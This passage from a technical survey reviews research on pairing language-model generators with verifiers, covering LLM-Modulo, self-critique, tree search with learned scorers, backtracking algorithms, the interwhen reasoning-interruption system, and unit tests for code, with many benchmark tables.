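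Hard critics check correctness and may be simulators, unit tests or plan validators such as VAL. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences, and the design allows these critics to be language models. A controller collects the critics' objections and adds them to the next prompt. The loop ends when at least all the hard critics accept a plan or the budget runs out.

The system's soundness comes from its hard critics, so any plan it returns is correct relative to the domain model. Its completeness depends on the generator, because the critics can only accept plans that the language model has proposed. The language model can also help draft the domain model, which a human expert then corrects once for each domain.

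Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner, a program that searches for plans by itself, can use orders of magnitude less computation than LLM-Modulo on problems the planner can handle. They intend LLM-Modulo for problems that nobody can state fully in a planner's language. Writing several critics that each check one aspect of a plan is often easier than writing a program that solves the whole problem.

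### GPT-4 as its own critic

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compares self-critique with sound verification on four tasks, with 100 problems each. One is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Another is graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The other two are Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action.

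In the self-critique runs, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. After each rejection, the next prompt included all earlier answers and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the judge with a sound verifier. In one version, the verifier reported only that the answer was wrong, and in another it identified the first error. Finally, they removed the feedback and kept resending the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

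| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier: "wrong" | Verifier: first error | Same prompt, 15 times | Same prompt, 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, though the drops in the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld were only a few problems each. Accuracy fell mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers, so the loop discarded them and often ended on a worse one. When the researchers tested GPT-4's verdicts separately, it rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. In ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones, which was accurate enough to raise the share of problems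 solved from 40% to 55%.

The sound verifier raised accuracy on every task. Without a verifier, a majority vote among 15 answers solved 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% of the problems, about the same as a single attempt.

### What the error messages were worth

Sending the same prompt again without feedback kept most of the gain. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 repeats did about as well as any form of feedback. In the Game of 24, 15 repeats did somewhat worse than feedback, but 25 did slightly better. Most of the improvement on these tasks came from having many guesses and a program that could identify a correct one.

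Asking again without feedback also takes less compute. When each prompt includes feedback, it also contains all the earlier attempts, so the total text the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of attempts, instead of in direct proportion to that number.

In Blocksworld, by contrast, naming the first error brought the share of problems solved to 87%, compared with 68% for the same number of plain repeats, a gap too large to be chance. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each problem, then by the coverage formula 15 independent attempts would solve more than 99.9% of them. Plain repeats solved only 68%, so GPT-4 had almost no chance on roughly a third of the problems, however many attempts it made. Error messages seem to have made some of those problems solvable, which would explain the gap.

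A message such as "B is not clear at step 5" suggests moving A out of the way or stacking B earlier. A message that two connected points in a network have the same colour gives much less guidance on how to recolour the rest. On the three tasks where the researchers tried listing every error, this feedback led to slightly fewer solved problems than naming only the first error.

An error message is therefore worth including only when the generator can use it. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which used VAL on a replanning task, reports a similar pattern. Feedback about specific errors occasionally helped the model fix a nearly correct plan, but it did not reliably make up for planning ability the model lacked.

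### When the generator rarely proposes a valid plan

With VAL checking plans for up to 15 rounds, Kambhampati and colleagues reported 82% of problems solved in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. The figure was about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names changed. VAL works equally well with any names, so the difference must come from the generator.

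The GPT-4 experiments support the same conclusion. Fifteen attempts solved only 9% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success on every problem, they would have solved about 46%. On most of the problems, GPT-4 almost never wrote a valid plan. Because of the verifier, the system returned no plan in these cases instead of a wrong one.

The same weakness appears in travel planning, a more practical setting. The TravelPlanner benchmark gives a model a request in ordinary language, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400, along with data on flights, hotels and restaurants. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) turned the benchmark's rules into critics. Some checked the plan's format, some checked common sense (for instance, that the plan does not repeat restaurants), and others checked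 the user's demands, such as budget and room type.

With up to ten rounds of feedback on 180 requests, the share of plans that passed every rule rose from 4.4% to 20.6% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0% to 5% for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo still failed to produce an acceptable plan for about four out of five requests.

A plan has to satisfy all the rules at once, which is much harder than satisfying most of them. GPT-4-Turbo's single attempts passed 85% of the individual common-sense checks and 52% of the checks on the user's demands. The rules also interact, since changing the hotel can change both the transport and the total cost. The critics for budget and room type were among those that rejected plans most often.

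With the same checks, a better generator produces passing plans much more often. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes an adapted version of TravelPlanner in which the models received a message for each check. On the same 50 requests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced a passing plan 90% of the time, and the small Qwen3-4B 16% of the time. Both identified all the user's requirements about equally often (86% and 84%), so the smaller model mostly failed at building a plan that met them.

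A trip can pass the checks and still be unpleasant. *Trip+* (2026) found that 99% of the valid plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had problems of pace that the validity check did not rule out, such as overfull days, too little rest or tight connections.

### How accurate a scorer must be before tree search pays

Where no validator exists, a learned scorer has to judge the candidates. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate such a scorer, which they call a discriminator, has to be. They used SQL queries and school word problems instead of classical planning, and the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama as the generator.

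The simplest method tested was re-ranking, also called best of N. In iterative correction, the model repeatedly revises its best answer. Tree search extends partial answers. The generator provisionally completes each one, and the scores of these completions determine which to extend next.

To control how accurate the scores were, the researchers took true scores from the answer key and reversed a chosen share at random. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 90% it improved sharply and began to overtake them. A high score on a wrong partial answer is especially harmful in tree search, because the search builds on that answer and explores little else.

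Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. Even with a perfect scorer, it did only slightly better than re-ranking on SQL. It solved 76.2% of the Spider questions, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking, and 29.3% of the questions in Bird, a harder database set, compared with 27.0%.

The language models tested as scorers mostly fell short of 90% accuracy. Given one right and one wrong query from Spider, CodeLlama scored the right one higher 58.2% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 76.5%. In half of a sample of CodeLlama's mistakes on Bird, the query it scored higher could not run. A rule that gives such queries a score of zero raised its accuracy from 58.2% to 78.7% on Spider and from 49.4% to 78.8% on Bird. On the word problems, the same rule added only 2.3 points, presumably because a Python program with faulty reasoning usually still runs.

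Giving the scorers the results of each query helped further, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo scorer reached 90% on Spider. But tree search with these scorers was not significantly better than re-ranking. With the best scorer, re-ranking solved 70.3% of the Spider questions and tree search solved 67.5%.

### o1 with a verifier

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that the o1-preview version solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and 52.8% of their Mystery versions. On problems with up to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 24%.

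They then ran o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini in a loop with sound verifiers and feedback, for up to ten rounds on most tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which some wrong pushes cannot be undone.

| Task | o1-preview alone | With verifier | o1-mini alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld | 23.7 | 98.2 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
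| Sokoban | 12.7 | 43.6 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Hard graph colouring | 64.0 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 |
| Travel planning | 10.0 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 41.1 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4.0 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The researchers did not test repeated attempts without feedback, but applying the coverage formula to the average success rate gives an upper limit on what such attempts would solve. At 1.7% per attempt, ten independent attempts by o1-mini would solve at most about 16% of the travel requests, while the feedback loop solved 41%. At 23.7% per attempt, seven independent attempts by o1-preview would solve at most about 85% of the hard Blocksworld problems, while the loop solved 98% in seven rounds. The feedback therefore probably helped on both tasks. However, the estimate for o1-mini is rough because its 1.7% is only three requests out of 180, and some of the feedback may have corrected only the format.

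The low scores in trip planning may partly result from how the benchmark counts travel days. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), the benchmark's answer key counts a day of travel as a day spent in both cities. GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure and lost marks for plans that a traveller might consider correct.

Verification cost little, but the extra rounds with o1-preview raised the cost of the hard Blocksworld problems from $52 to $139 and that of the travel requests from $68 to $432. Querying a cheap model repeatedly was sometimes better value. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with a verifier and up to 50 rounds reached 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all the standard Blocksworld problems in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer.

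The loop also handles unsolvable problems poorly. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. The model identified 27% as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. A validator would reject all of those plans, but rejecting plans never proves that no valid plan exists, so the system would keep asking until its budget ran out.

### Current models without a verifier

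In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (February 2025), Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues still judged language models poorly suited to planning on their own. Newer models have overturned that view. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight domains from an international planning competition. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the plans. In the second column, random strings replace all the names in the problems.

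| System | Problems solved (of 360) | With names obscured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best classical planner, and obscuring the names reduced its total by only 14. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved seven fewer problems with the names obscured. The models used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core.

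VAL was still useful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems. Corrêa and colleagues did not let the models try again after a rejection, so the experiment does not show how many of those problems Gemini would have solved in a verifier loop.

Other recent results are much weaker. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 problems described in ordinary language, ten of them impossible. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable problems when the model wrote a complete plan before acting. When the model acted step by step and the run ended at the first impossible action, the best result was 40%. The set-ups recognised impossible problems less than 10% of the time. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and well behind the best models of 2026, so these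 figures do not contradict those for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models could have read the task, written a full plan and then carried it out, so acting step by step need not have been harder. Instead, they mostly acted without inspecting the current situation, and most failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions were not met. Adding a language model as critic did not help. A validator could have caught these errors, but only by replaying the plan in a simulation first. Asking again may be too late after a system has taken a wrong action in the real world.

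### Whether a model can check its own plans

Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models cannot verify plans and therefore cannot improve them through self-critique. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this claim with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). Their prompt told the model to check plans the way VAL does, by looking up each action's preconditions, checking them and writing down the resulting situation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after up to ten rounds of criticism from the model itself or from VAL.

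| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Hard Logistics | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

For the first and third rows, the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote.

Most of the gain came from the instructions. In a separate test on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, self-critique raised accuracy from about 56% to 80% with the full instructions, but only to 57.5% when the prompt no longer told the model to verify each action. Some of the earlier failures of self-critique may therefore have come from how researchers prompted for it. The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, but Gemma 2, a much smaller model, did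 not improve.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) asked models only to judge whether given plans were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and mostly erred by rejecting valid plans. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model for a rule-based checker. This method gave no verdict for 7% of the plans and was right on 95.9% of the rest. The checker applied its rules exactly, but GPT-5's translations did not always match the plans.

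The claim that models cannot verify plans was accurate for GPT-4 on several tasks, but it no longer holds for the best models on short plans. GPT-4 often rejected correct answers, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes were mostly acceptances of wrong plans, which then reach the user.

When the generator is weak, even a low rate of false acceptances can make a large share of the accepted plans invalid. Ramani and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans. More than half of the plans in their test were valid, so hardly any of the accepted ones were wrong. Suppose instead that only one plan in 100 is valid, as with a weak generator on hard problems. Out of 10,000 proposals, GPT-5 would then accept about 100 valid plans and nearly 50 invalid ones, so about a third of the accepted plans would fail. VAL would accept only the valid ones and use almost no compute.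 But VAL needs a domain model, and where nobody has written one, a learned scorer such as that of Kwok and colleagues may be the only check available.

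## Checking unfinished reasoning and going back

In the Blocksworld example, the validator rejected a six-step plan at step 5, although its first two steps were fine. A system that checks only finished plans throws those two steps away and asks for a new plan. If it checked after every step, it could keep them and redo the rest.

### What a prefix check saves

Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and the generator gets each one right half the time. A system that checks only finished answers needs 2^10 = 1,024 full attempts on average to get a correct one, or 10,240 steps. If it instead checks each step and regenerates the ones that fail, it needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 steps in all.

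Stopping bad attempts early explains only part of this reduction in steps. If the system checked every step but started from scratch after each error, it would still need 2,046 steps on average. The rest comes from keeping the steps that passed.

If an answer needs D steps and each succeeds with probability p, the average number of generated steps is D/p^D with a single check at the end and D/p with a check at every step. The gap is small for short answers and reliable generators. At p = 0.9, a ten-step answer takes about 29 generated steps with a final check and 11 with a check at every step. A hundred-step answer takes about 3.8 million with a final check and 111 with a check at every step.

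*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves this result for a generator that writes zeros and ones at random when the only acceptable answer is a string of D zeros. Token masking, which the database systems use, is even faster on this task because it never samples an illegal token.

### Dead ends

These figures are based on the assumption that every prefix that passes the check can still lead to a right answer, which is false for many tasks. In the Game of 24, for example, one solution for the numbers 4, 4, 6 and 8 is (6 − 4) × (4 + 8). Starting with 8 × 6 = 48 is legal and the arithmetic is correct, but the remaining numbers, 4, 4 and 48, cannot make 24. A verifier that checks only the arithmetic accepts the move, and a system that never goes back will try second steps until its budget runs out.

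Going back lets a system recover from a step that passes the check but leads nowhere. In the ten-step task, suppose that half of the first steps that pass the check are traps, after which every attempt at the second step fails. A system that never goes back gets stuck half the time. A system that redraws the previous step after five rejections in a row needs about 27 tries on average to finish: 4 to find a good first step, 5 wasted in a trap and 18 for the other nine steps. It also needs a few extra tries because five rejections in a row sometimes happen after a good step.

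This works because the trap is visible immediately. If it became visible only at step 10, the system would try many versions of steps 2 to 9 before reconsidering step 1.

The query-complexity paper rules out such traps by defining an ideal verifier that accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation satisfies the constraint. For hard problems, nobody knows how to build a fast version of this verifier. One example is choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice only requires adding up the chosen numbers. An ideal prefix check would solve the whole problem, because the system could go through the list and check, for each number, whether the total was still reachable with it and without it. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly, so the ideal check must be just as hard.

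The generator can also create dead ends of its own, as the paper's main theorem shows. The task is to write D bits with an even number of ones. The generator writes the first D − 1 bits at random. Unless they match one secret string, it then always adds a last bit that makes the number of ones odd. Only one of its possible outputs is therefore acceptable, and nothing reveals the secret until the system happens to hit it. The theorem states that any algorithm without a prefix check needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the generator on average, which is 1,024 for D = 11. (Trying every string once in random order would take about half as many, but the growth is still exponential.)

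The ideal verifier would not help with this task either. It would accept every unfinished string of bits, because any of them can still end with an even number of ones. But the generator gives the correct last bit a probability of zero. A useful prefix check here would have to account for what the generator can write as well as what the rule allows.

### Erasing several tokens at once

The algorithm in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* checks the prefix after each new token. If the check fails, it erases the last B tokens, not just the newest one, because an earlier token often caused the failure. It replaces them with the generator's most probable tokens and then resumes sampling. It can do this at most Q times per answer. After that, it continues without checking, so it makes errors less common but doesn't guarantee a valid result.

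The researchers first tried this on a small model that they had trained to write strings of correctly nested brackets. They collected prefixes that could still have led to a valid string but after which the model had made an error. When the model continued from these prefixes, about 33% of its strings were valid. Erasing one token first raised this to 37%, erasing four to 59% and erasing eight to 79%. The prefixes were unlike the training data, and the model handled unfamiliar text badly.

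The next experiment used CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model from Meta. The researchers asked it 100 times for eight test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list, and counted how many of the 800 were correct and different from one another. At first, a small learned scorer determined when to go back, using the generator's internal activations. The researchers then replaced it with a rule-based verifier written for this task. The table gives the average of five runs and its standard error.

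| Check on the prefix | Q | B | Distinct correct test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 66.0% ± 4.2 |
| Random verdicts | 4 | 4 | 66.3% ± 2.7 |
| Learned scorer | 4 | 4 | 71.4% ± 1.1 |
| Learned scorer | 10 | 4 | 69.2% ± 2.5 |
| Rule-based verifier | 4 | 4 | 71.9% ± 2.2 |
| Rule-based verifier | 10 | 4 | 71.7% ± 1.5 |

The rule-based verifier made no mistakes in identifying errors, but it scored only half a point higher than the learned scorer. The researchers conclude that the generator probably limited the results. The gain from either check is also uncertain, since it is not much larger than the standard error. The gain was clearer when the generator sampled more randomly and made more mistakes. In one such setting, the learned scorer raised the result from 26.9% to 44.0%.

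Going back can also do harm, because each time the algorithm erases good text, the generator has to write that part again and may get it wrong. The researchers use this to explain why a larger allowance did not help, and it fits another of their results. The learned scorer did better in every comparison when it went back only if nearly certain of an error. With the settings in the table, requiring near certainty improved the result from 67.6% to 71.4%. Rewriting with the most probable tokens may also produce repeated test cases, which the score does not count.

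### Going back when the scores are wrong

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) later studied how well backtracking copes with a scorer that makes errors. They first show how small errors build up, using a generator that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability and a rule that forbids *c*. A correct sampler would write *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose a learned scorer overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%. A system that picks each letter in proportion to its score then writes *a* 52.4% of the time. This is hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 it means about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, when chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 100.

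The VGB algorithm chooses at random between adding a token to the current prefix and deleting its last one. The weight for deleting is the current prefix's score. The weight for adding a particular token is the generator's probability for that token times the score of the longer prefix. If the current prefix has a score of 0.6 but its continuations average only 0.2, the prefix was probably overrated, and VGB goes back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the continuations also average 0.6, it goes back half the time.

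VGB provably produces finished answers in almost the right proportions if the scores of unfinished answers stay within a fixed factor of their true values and the check on finished answers is exact. Because VGB deletes so often, the proven bound on its running time grows with the cube of the answer's length. A variant of the algorithm reduces this to the square, which is still a million for a 1,000-token answer.

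VGB also works with a plain rule in place of a learned scorer. Rohatgi and colleagues had a very small Qwen model write sentences of 32 tokens without the letter "e". Their score for a valid prefix is a constant α, between 0 and 1, raised to the power of the number of tokens still to come. If the generator gives a total probability of m to tokens without an "e", VGB goes back with probability

α/(α + m).

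With α = 0.8, the chance of going back is 50% when m is 0.8 and 99% when m is 0.01. VGB thus leaves a position where nearly everything the generator would naturally write breaks the rule, whereas masking forces the text to continue from there. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from masking across a wide range of α values.

VGB must make its moves one at a time. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a parallel method, Sequential Monte Carlo, can give similar guarantees. After each step, it copies the partial answers with high scores and drops those with low ones. It needs only as many rounds as the answer has steps, but the proven guarantee requires a number of partial answers that grows with the square of the answer's length. In experiments on 500 MATH problems with 32 partial answers, the method beat picking the best of 32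 finished answers on most problems. But the theory did not predict where it would do well, since scorers further from the true values often gave higher accuracy.

Longer answers can require a more accurate scorer because its errors multiply across steps. An error of 1% per step grows to a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps, while an error of 10% grows to a factor of nearly 14,000. Zhu and Lu (2026) show in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that if the error per step shrinks in proportion to 1/T for answers of T steps, Sequential Monte Carlo needs time that grows only polynomially with T instead of exponentially. They also prove that, in the worst case, avoiding exponential growth requires errors this small.

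*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies a different kind of score, the expected number of steps left to the goal. If these numbers are exact, the best possible procedure extends the best partial answer so far by one step, keeps the result if it is closer to the goal, and otherwise tries again from the same place. It never has to go back further than one step. If an adversary can change every number by a fixed percentage, some tasks take exponentially long for any algorithm, because a small percentage error in the distance to a far-off goal can hide which branch leads there. This does not contradict the guarantee for VGB, whose scores are chances of success.

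On 100 Game of 24 problems, a less strict version that can return to any earlier partial answer solved 81% with GPT-4 in two runs per problem. Tree of thoughts, a beam search in which the language model scores its own partial answers, solved 74% and used about a quarter more tokens.

### Interrupting a reasoning model

All these methods need a checkable prefix. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of free-form prose before they answer, full of guesses and reversals, which no simple program can parse. *interwhen* addresses this by asking the model for its current state. It runs the loop that LLM-Modulo uses to check finished plans within a single reasoning trace.

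At regular intervals, the system copies the reasoning so far and adds a short instruction to the copy. In the Game of 24, the instruction is the start of a sentence, which the model completes with the expression it has found so far, using about 20 tokens. In a maze, the model lists the start, the exit, each move and the number of turns, and a program compares this list with the maze. Meanwhile, the model continues its original reasoning, so a check that passes causes no delay.

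If the program finds an error, the system deletes everything written since the copy and inserts a message, such as a note that step 4 runs into a wall. For most tasks, the message is in the first person and begins with "Wait", as if the model had noticed the mistake itself. The model then continues from there. After more than five corrections, the system returns "No solution" instead of an answer.

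The program checks only what the model reports in the copy, which may differ from the model's final output. In Lean, a language for programs and proofs, the code in the copy sometimes compiled when the final code did not, so the system also checks the final code.

### Results with two models

The researchers tested the system on five sets of problems. Maze questions ask, for instance, how many right turns a path has. SpatialMap questions describe where objects are and ask about their relative positions. ZebraLogic puzzles give clues about who lives in which house. The Lean problems, from the Verina benchmark, ask for either a program or a formal specification of one. The main generator was Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba.

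The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the number of tokens relative to a single attempt in brackets. The "best of 2" and "best of 4" columns report coverage. The next column gives accuracy when the model itself picks one of four attempts.

| Task | One attempt | *interwhen* | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Model picks from 4 | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.5 | 98.6 (133%) | 90.4 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 90.3 |
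| SpatialMap | 74.7 | 87.5 (153%) | 79.1 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 97.2 (62%) | 98.8 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 95.0 |
| ZebraLogic, all | 95.5 | 97.9 (106%) | 98.4 | 99.5 | 93.8 | 17.2 |
| ZebraLogic, hardest | 79.2 | 89.6 (103%) | 94.3 | 97.4 | 70.3 | 1.2 |
| Lean programs | 56.1 | 71.6 (134%) | 65.6 | 74.6 | 56.6 | 51.9 |
| Lean specifications | 25.4 | 37.0 (127%) | 33.9 | 41.8 | 27.0 | 29.6 |

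*interwhen* beat a single attempt on every task. For the Lean programs, the verifier checked only that the code compiled, not that it did what the user wanted. Accuracy, measured by running test cases, rose by 15.5 points. The feedback included hints about Lean's syntax, and the gain suggests that many of the model's errors were in syntax rather than reasoning.

The model was poor at judging its own attempts. On the hardest ZebraLogic puzzles, it scored 70.3% when it chose from four attempts, worse than the 79.2% it scored with a single attempt. In another test, it scored 72.9% when it criticised and then revised each finished answer for up to four rounds.

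Tree of thoughts did far worse on these puzzles, at 1.2%, although it used almost nine times as many tokens as a single attempt. It kept two partial answers, and the model rated each on a scale from "sure" to "impossible". On the Lean tasks, the model gave nearly all partial answers the same rating, so the search had little basis for choosing between them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from the ratings, because tree of thoughts also made the model work in at most eight separate steps, which was probably too few for the largest puzzles. The researchers did not report running the same tree search with the rule-based verifier, which would be a fair test of rules against ratings.

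The results were weaker with QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Task | One attempt | *interwhen* | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85.8 | 87.8 (133%) | 91.5 | 94.7 | 69.3 |
| SpatialMap | 74.9 | 85.0 (156%) | 78.7 | 81.4 | 67.1 |
| Game of 24 | 83.7 | 89.1 (94%) | 93.9 | 97.7 | 74.1 |
| ZebraLogic, all | 76.1 | 77.9 (92%) | 82.9 | 86.6 | 16.2 |
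| ZebraLogic, hardest | 19.3 | 26.0 (88%) | 24.5 | 38.5 | 0.5 |
| Lean programs | 56.1 | 75.7 (114%) | 66.7 | 79.9 | 49.2 |
| Lean specifications | 37.6 | 44.4 (187%) | 40.2 | 48.7 | 33.9 |

On Maze, the gain shrank from 10 points to 2, and two independent attempts did better. On the hardest puzzles, the same verifier raised accuracy to only 26.0%, because QwQ-32B rarely came close to a solution.

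### When interrupting beats starting again

With Qwen3-30B, *interwhen* beat even four attempts with perfect selection on Maze and SpatialMap, but lost to two such attempts on the Game of 24 and ZebraLogic. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the intermediate check adds information beyond the final one. The final answer to a maze question is a number of turns. A wrong number does not show where the model left the path, but checking the moves finds the exact step. In the Game of 24, the intermediate and final checks are the same. A rejection shows only that one expression does not work, which gives the model little help in finding another.

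It also matters whether the model's mistakes are accidental or persistent. On the Game of 24 and ZebraLogic, three more attempts by Qwen3-30B solved nearly nine in ten of the problems that its first attempt had missed. Its mistakes there were mostly accidents, which starting again fixes. On Maze and SpatialMap, three more attempts solved only about a quarter of the missed problems. The model kept failing on the same questions, so it needed new information. This would also explain the Maze result for QwQ-32B. With the same check, three more attempts by that model solved more than 60% of the problems it had missed, so its mistakes were less persistent.

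Some of the new information was about how to read the question. In one SpatialMap message, "north" is defined as exactly north, not north-east. Some Maze questions are about whether the exit lies in a certain direction from the start. If the model answers wrongly, it gets a message that its yes or no is incorrect, which gives away the answer. A program that can check these answers can also work them out, so a user with that program would not need the language model.

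A better prompt produced much of the same gain. When the researchers put the required format for intermediate steps into the original question, with no verifier, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 95.5% on Maze and from 74.7% to 83.3% on SpatialMap. Adding the verifier raised it further, to 98.7% and 86.1%, so the format alone accounts for about 7 of the 10 points gained on Maze.

The system uses fewer tokens on the Game of 24 because it ends the reasoning as soon as the model finds a correct expression and the verifier confirms it. Most of this saving is possible without a verifier. A variant that stopped once the model had repeated the same answer a set number of times used 32% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, while the full system used 38% fewer.

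The comparison also overstates how many tokens plain sampling needs, because the researchers counted the tokens of all attempts, even when the first was right. A program can check a finished Game of 24 expression or ZebraLogic solution, so a system needs a second attempt only if the first one fails. On the Game of 24, allowing up to two attempts would then use about 105% of the tokens of one attempt and reach 98.8% accuracy. On the hardest ZebraLogic puzzles, it would use about 121% of the tokens and reach 94.3% accuracy, compared with 103% and 89.6% for *interwhen*. Token use would be somewhat higher if failed attempts tend to be longer. This approach would not work for the Lean programs, because the compiler cannot identify the right one among several working programs.

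## Program code: unit tests as verifiers

A compiler can confirm that a program is well formed, but not that it does what the user wanted. Programmers usually check this with unit tests, which run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. For a function that should return the positive numbers in a list, a test might supply 3, −1 and 4 and expect 3 and 4. These tests take little compute and no human judgement to run, so they are an obvious verifier for code that a language model writes.

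A program can pass every test and still be wrong, because the tests try only a few inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that wrongly turned every number into a whole number. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but it would have turned 2.5 into 2. No practical set of tests removes this risk, since even a function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion.

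A test can also reject a correct program, for instance when its author wrote down one expected result where several would be acceptable.

### Coverage on software tasks in 2024

Brown and colleagues also tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from GitHub projects. The model edits the project's code, and the project's own tests check the result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of the issues, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. On the programming-contest problems, the very small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000.

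Sampling a cheap model several times could also cost less than sampling an expensive one once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

In all these figures, an answer counts as right if it passes the tests, but the researchers found two faults in the tests. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which could give different results for the same program. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that did not sort its output passed on some runs and failed on others. Each new attempt is another chance to pass by accident, so repeated sampling makes accidental passes more likely. However, the overall results were similar when the researchers left out the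 affected problems.

The other fault, mentioned earlier, was that some tests for the contest problems rejected correct programs. Some problems allowed several correct outputs, but their tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that broke the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the description specified a positive number. A correct program passed these tests only if it happened to produce the expected output.

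### The ceiling on repeated sampling

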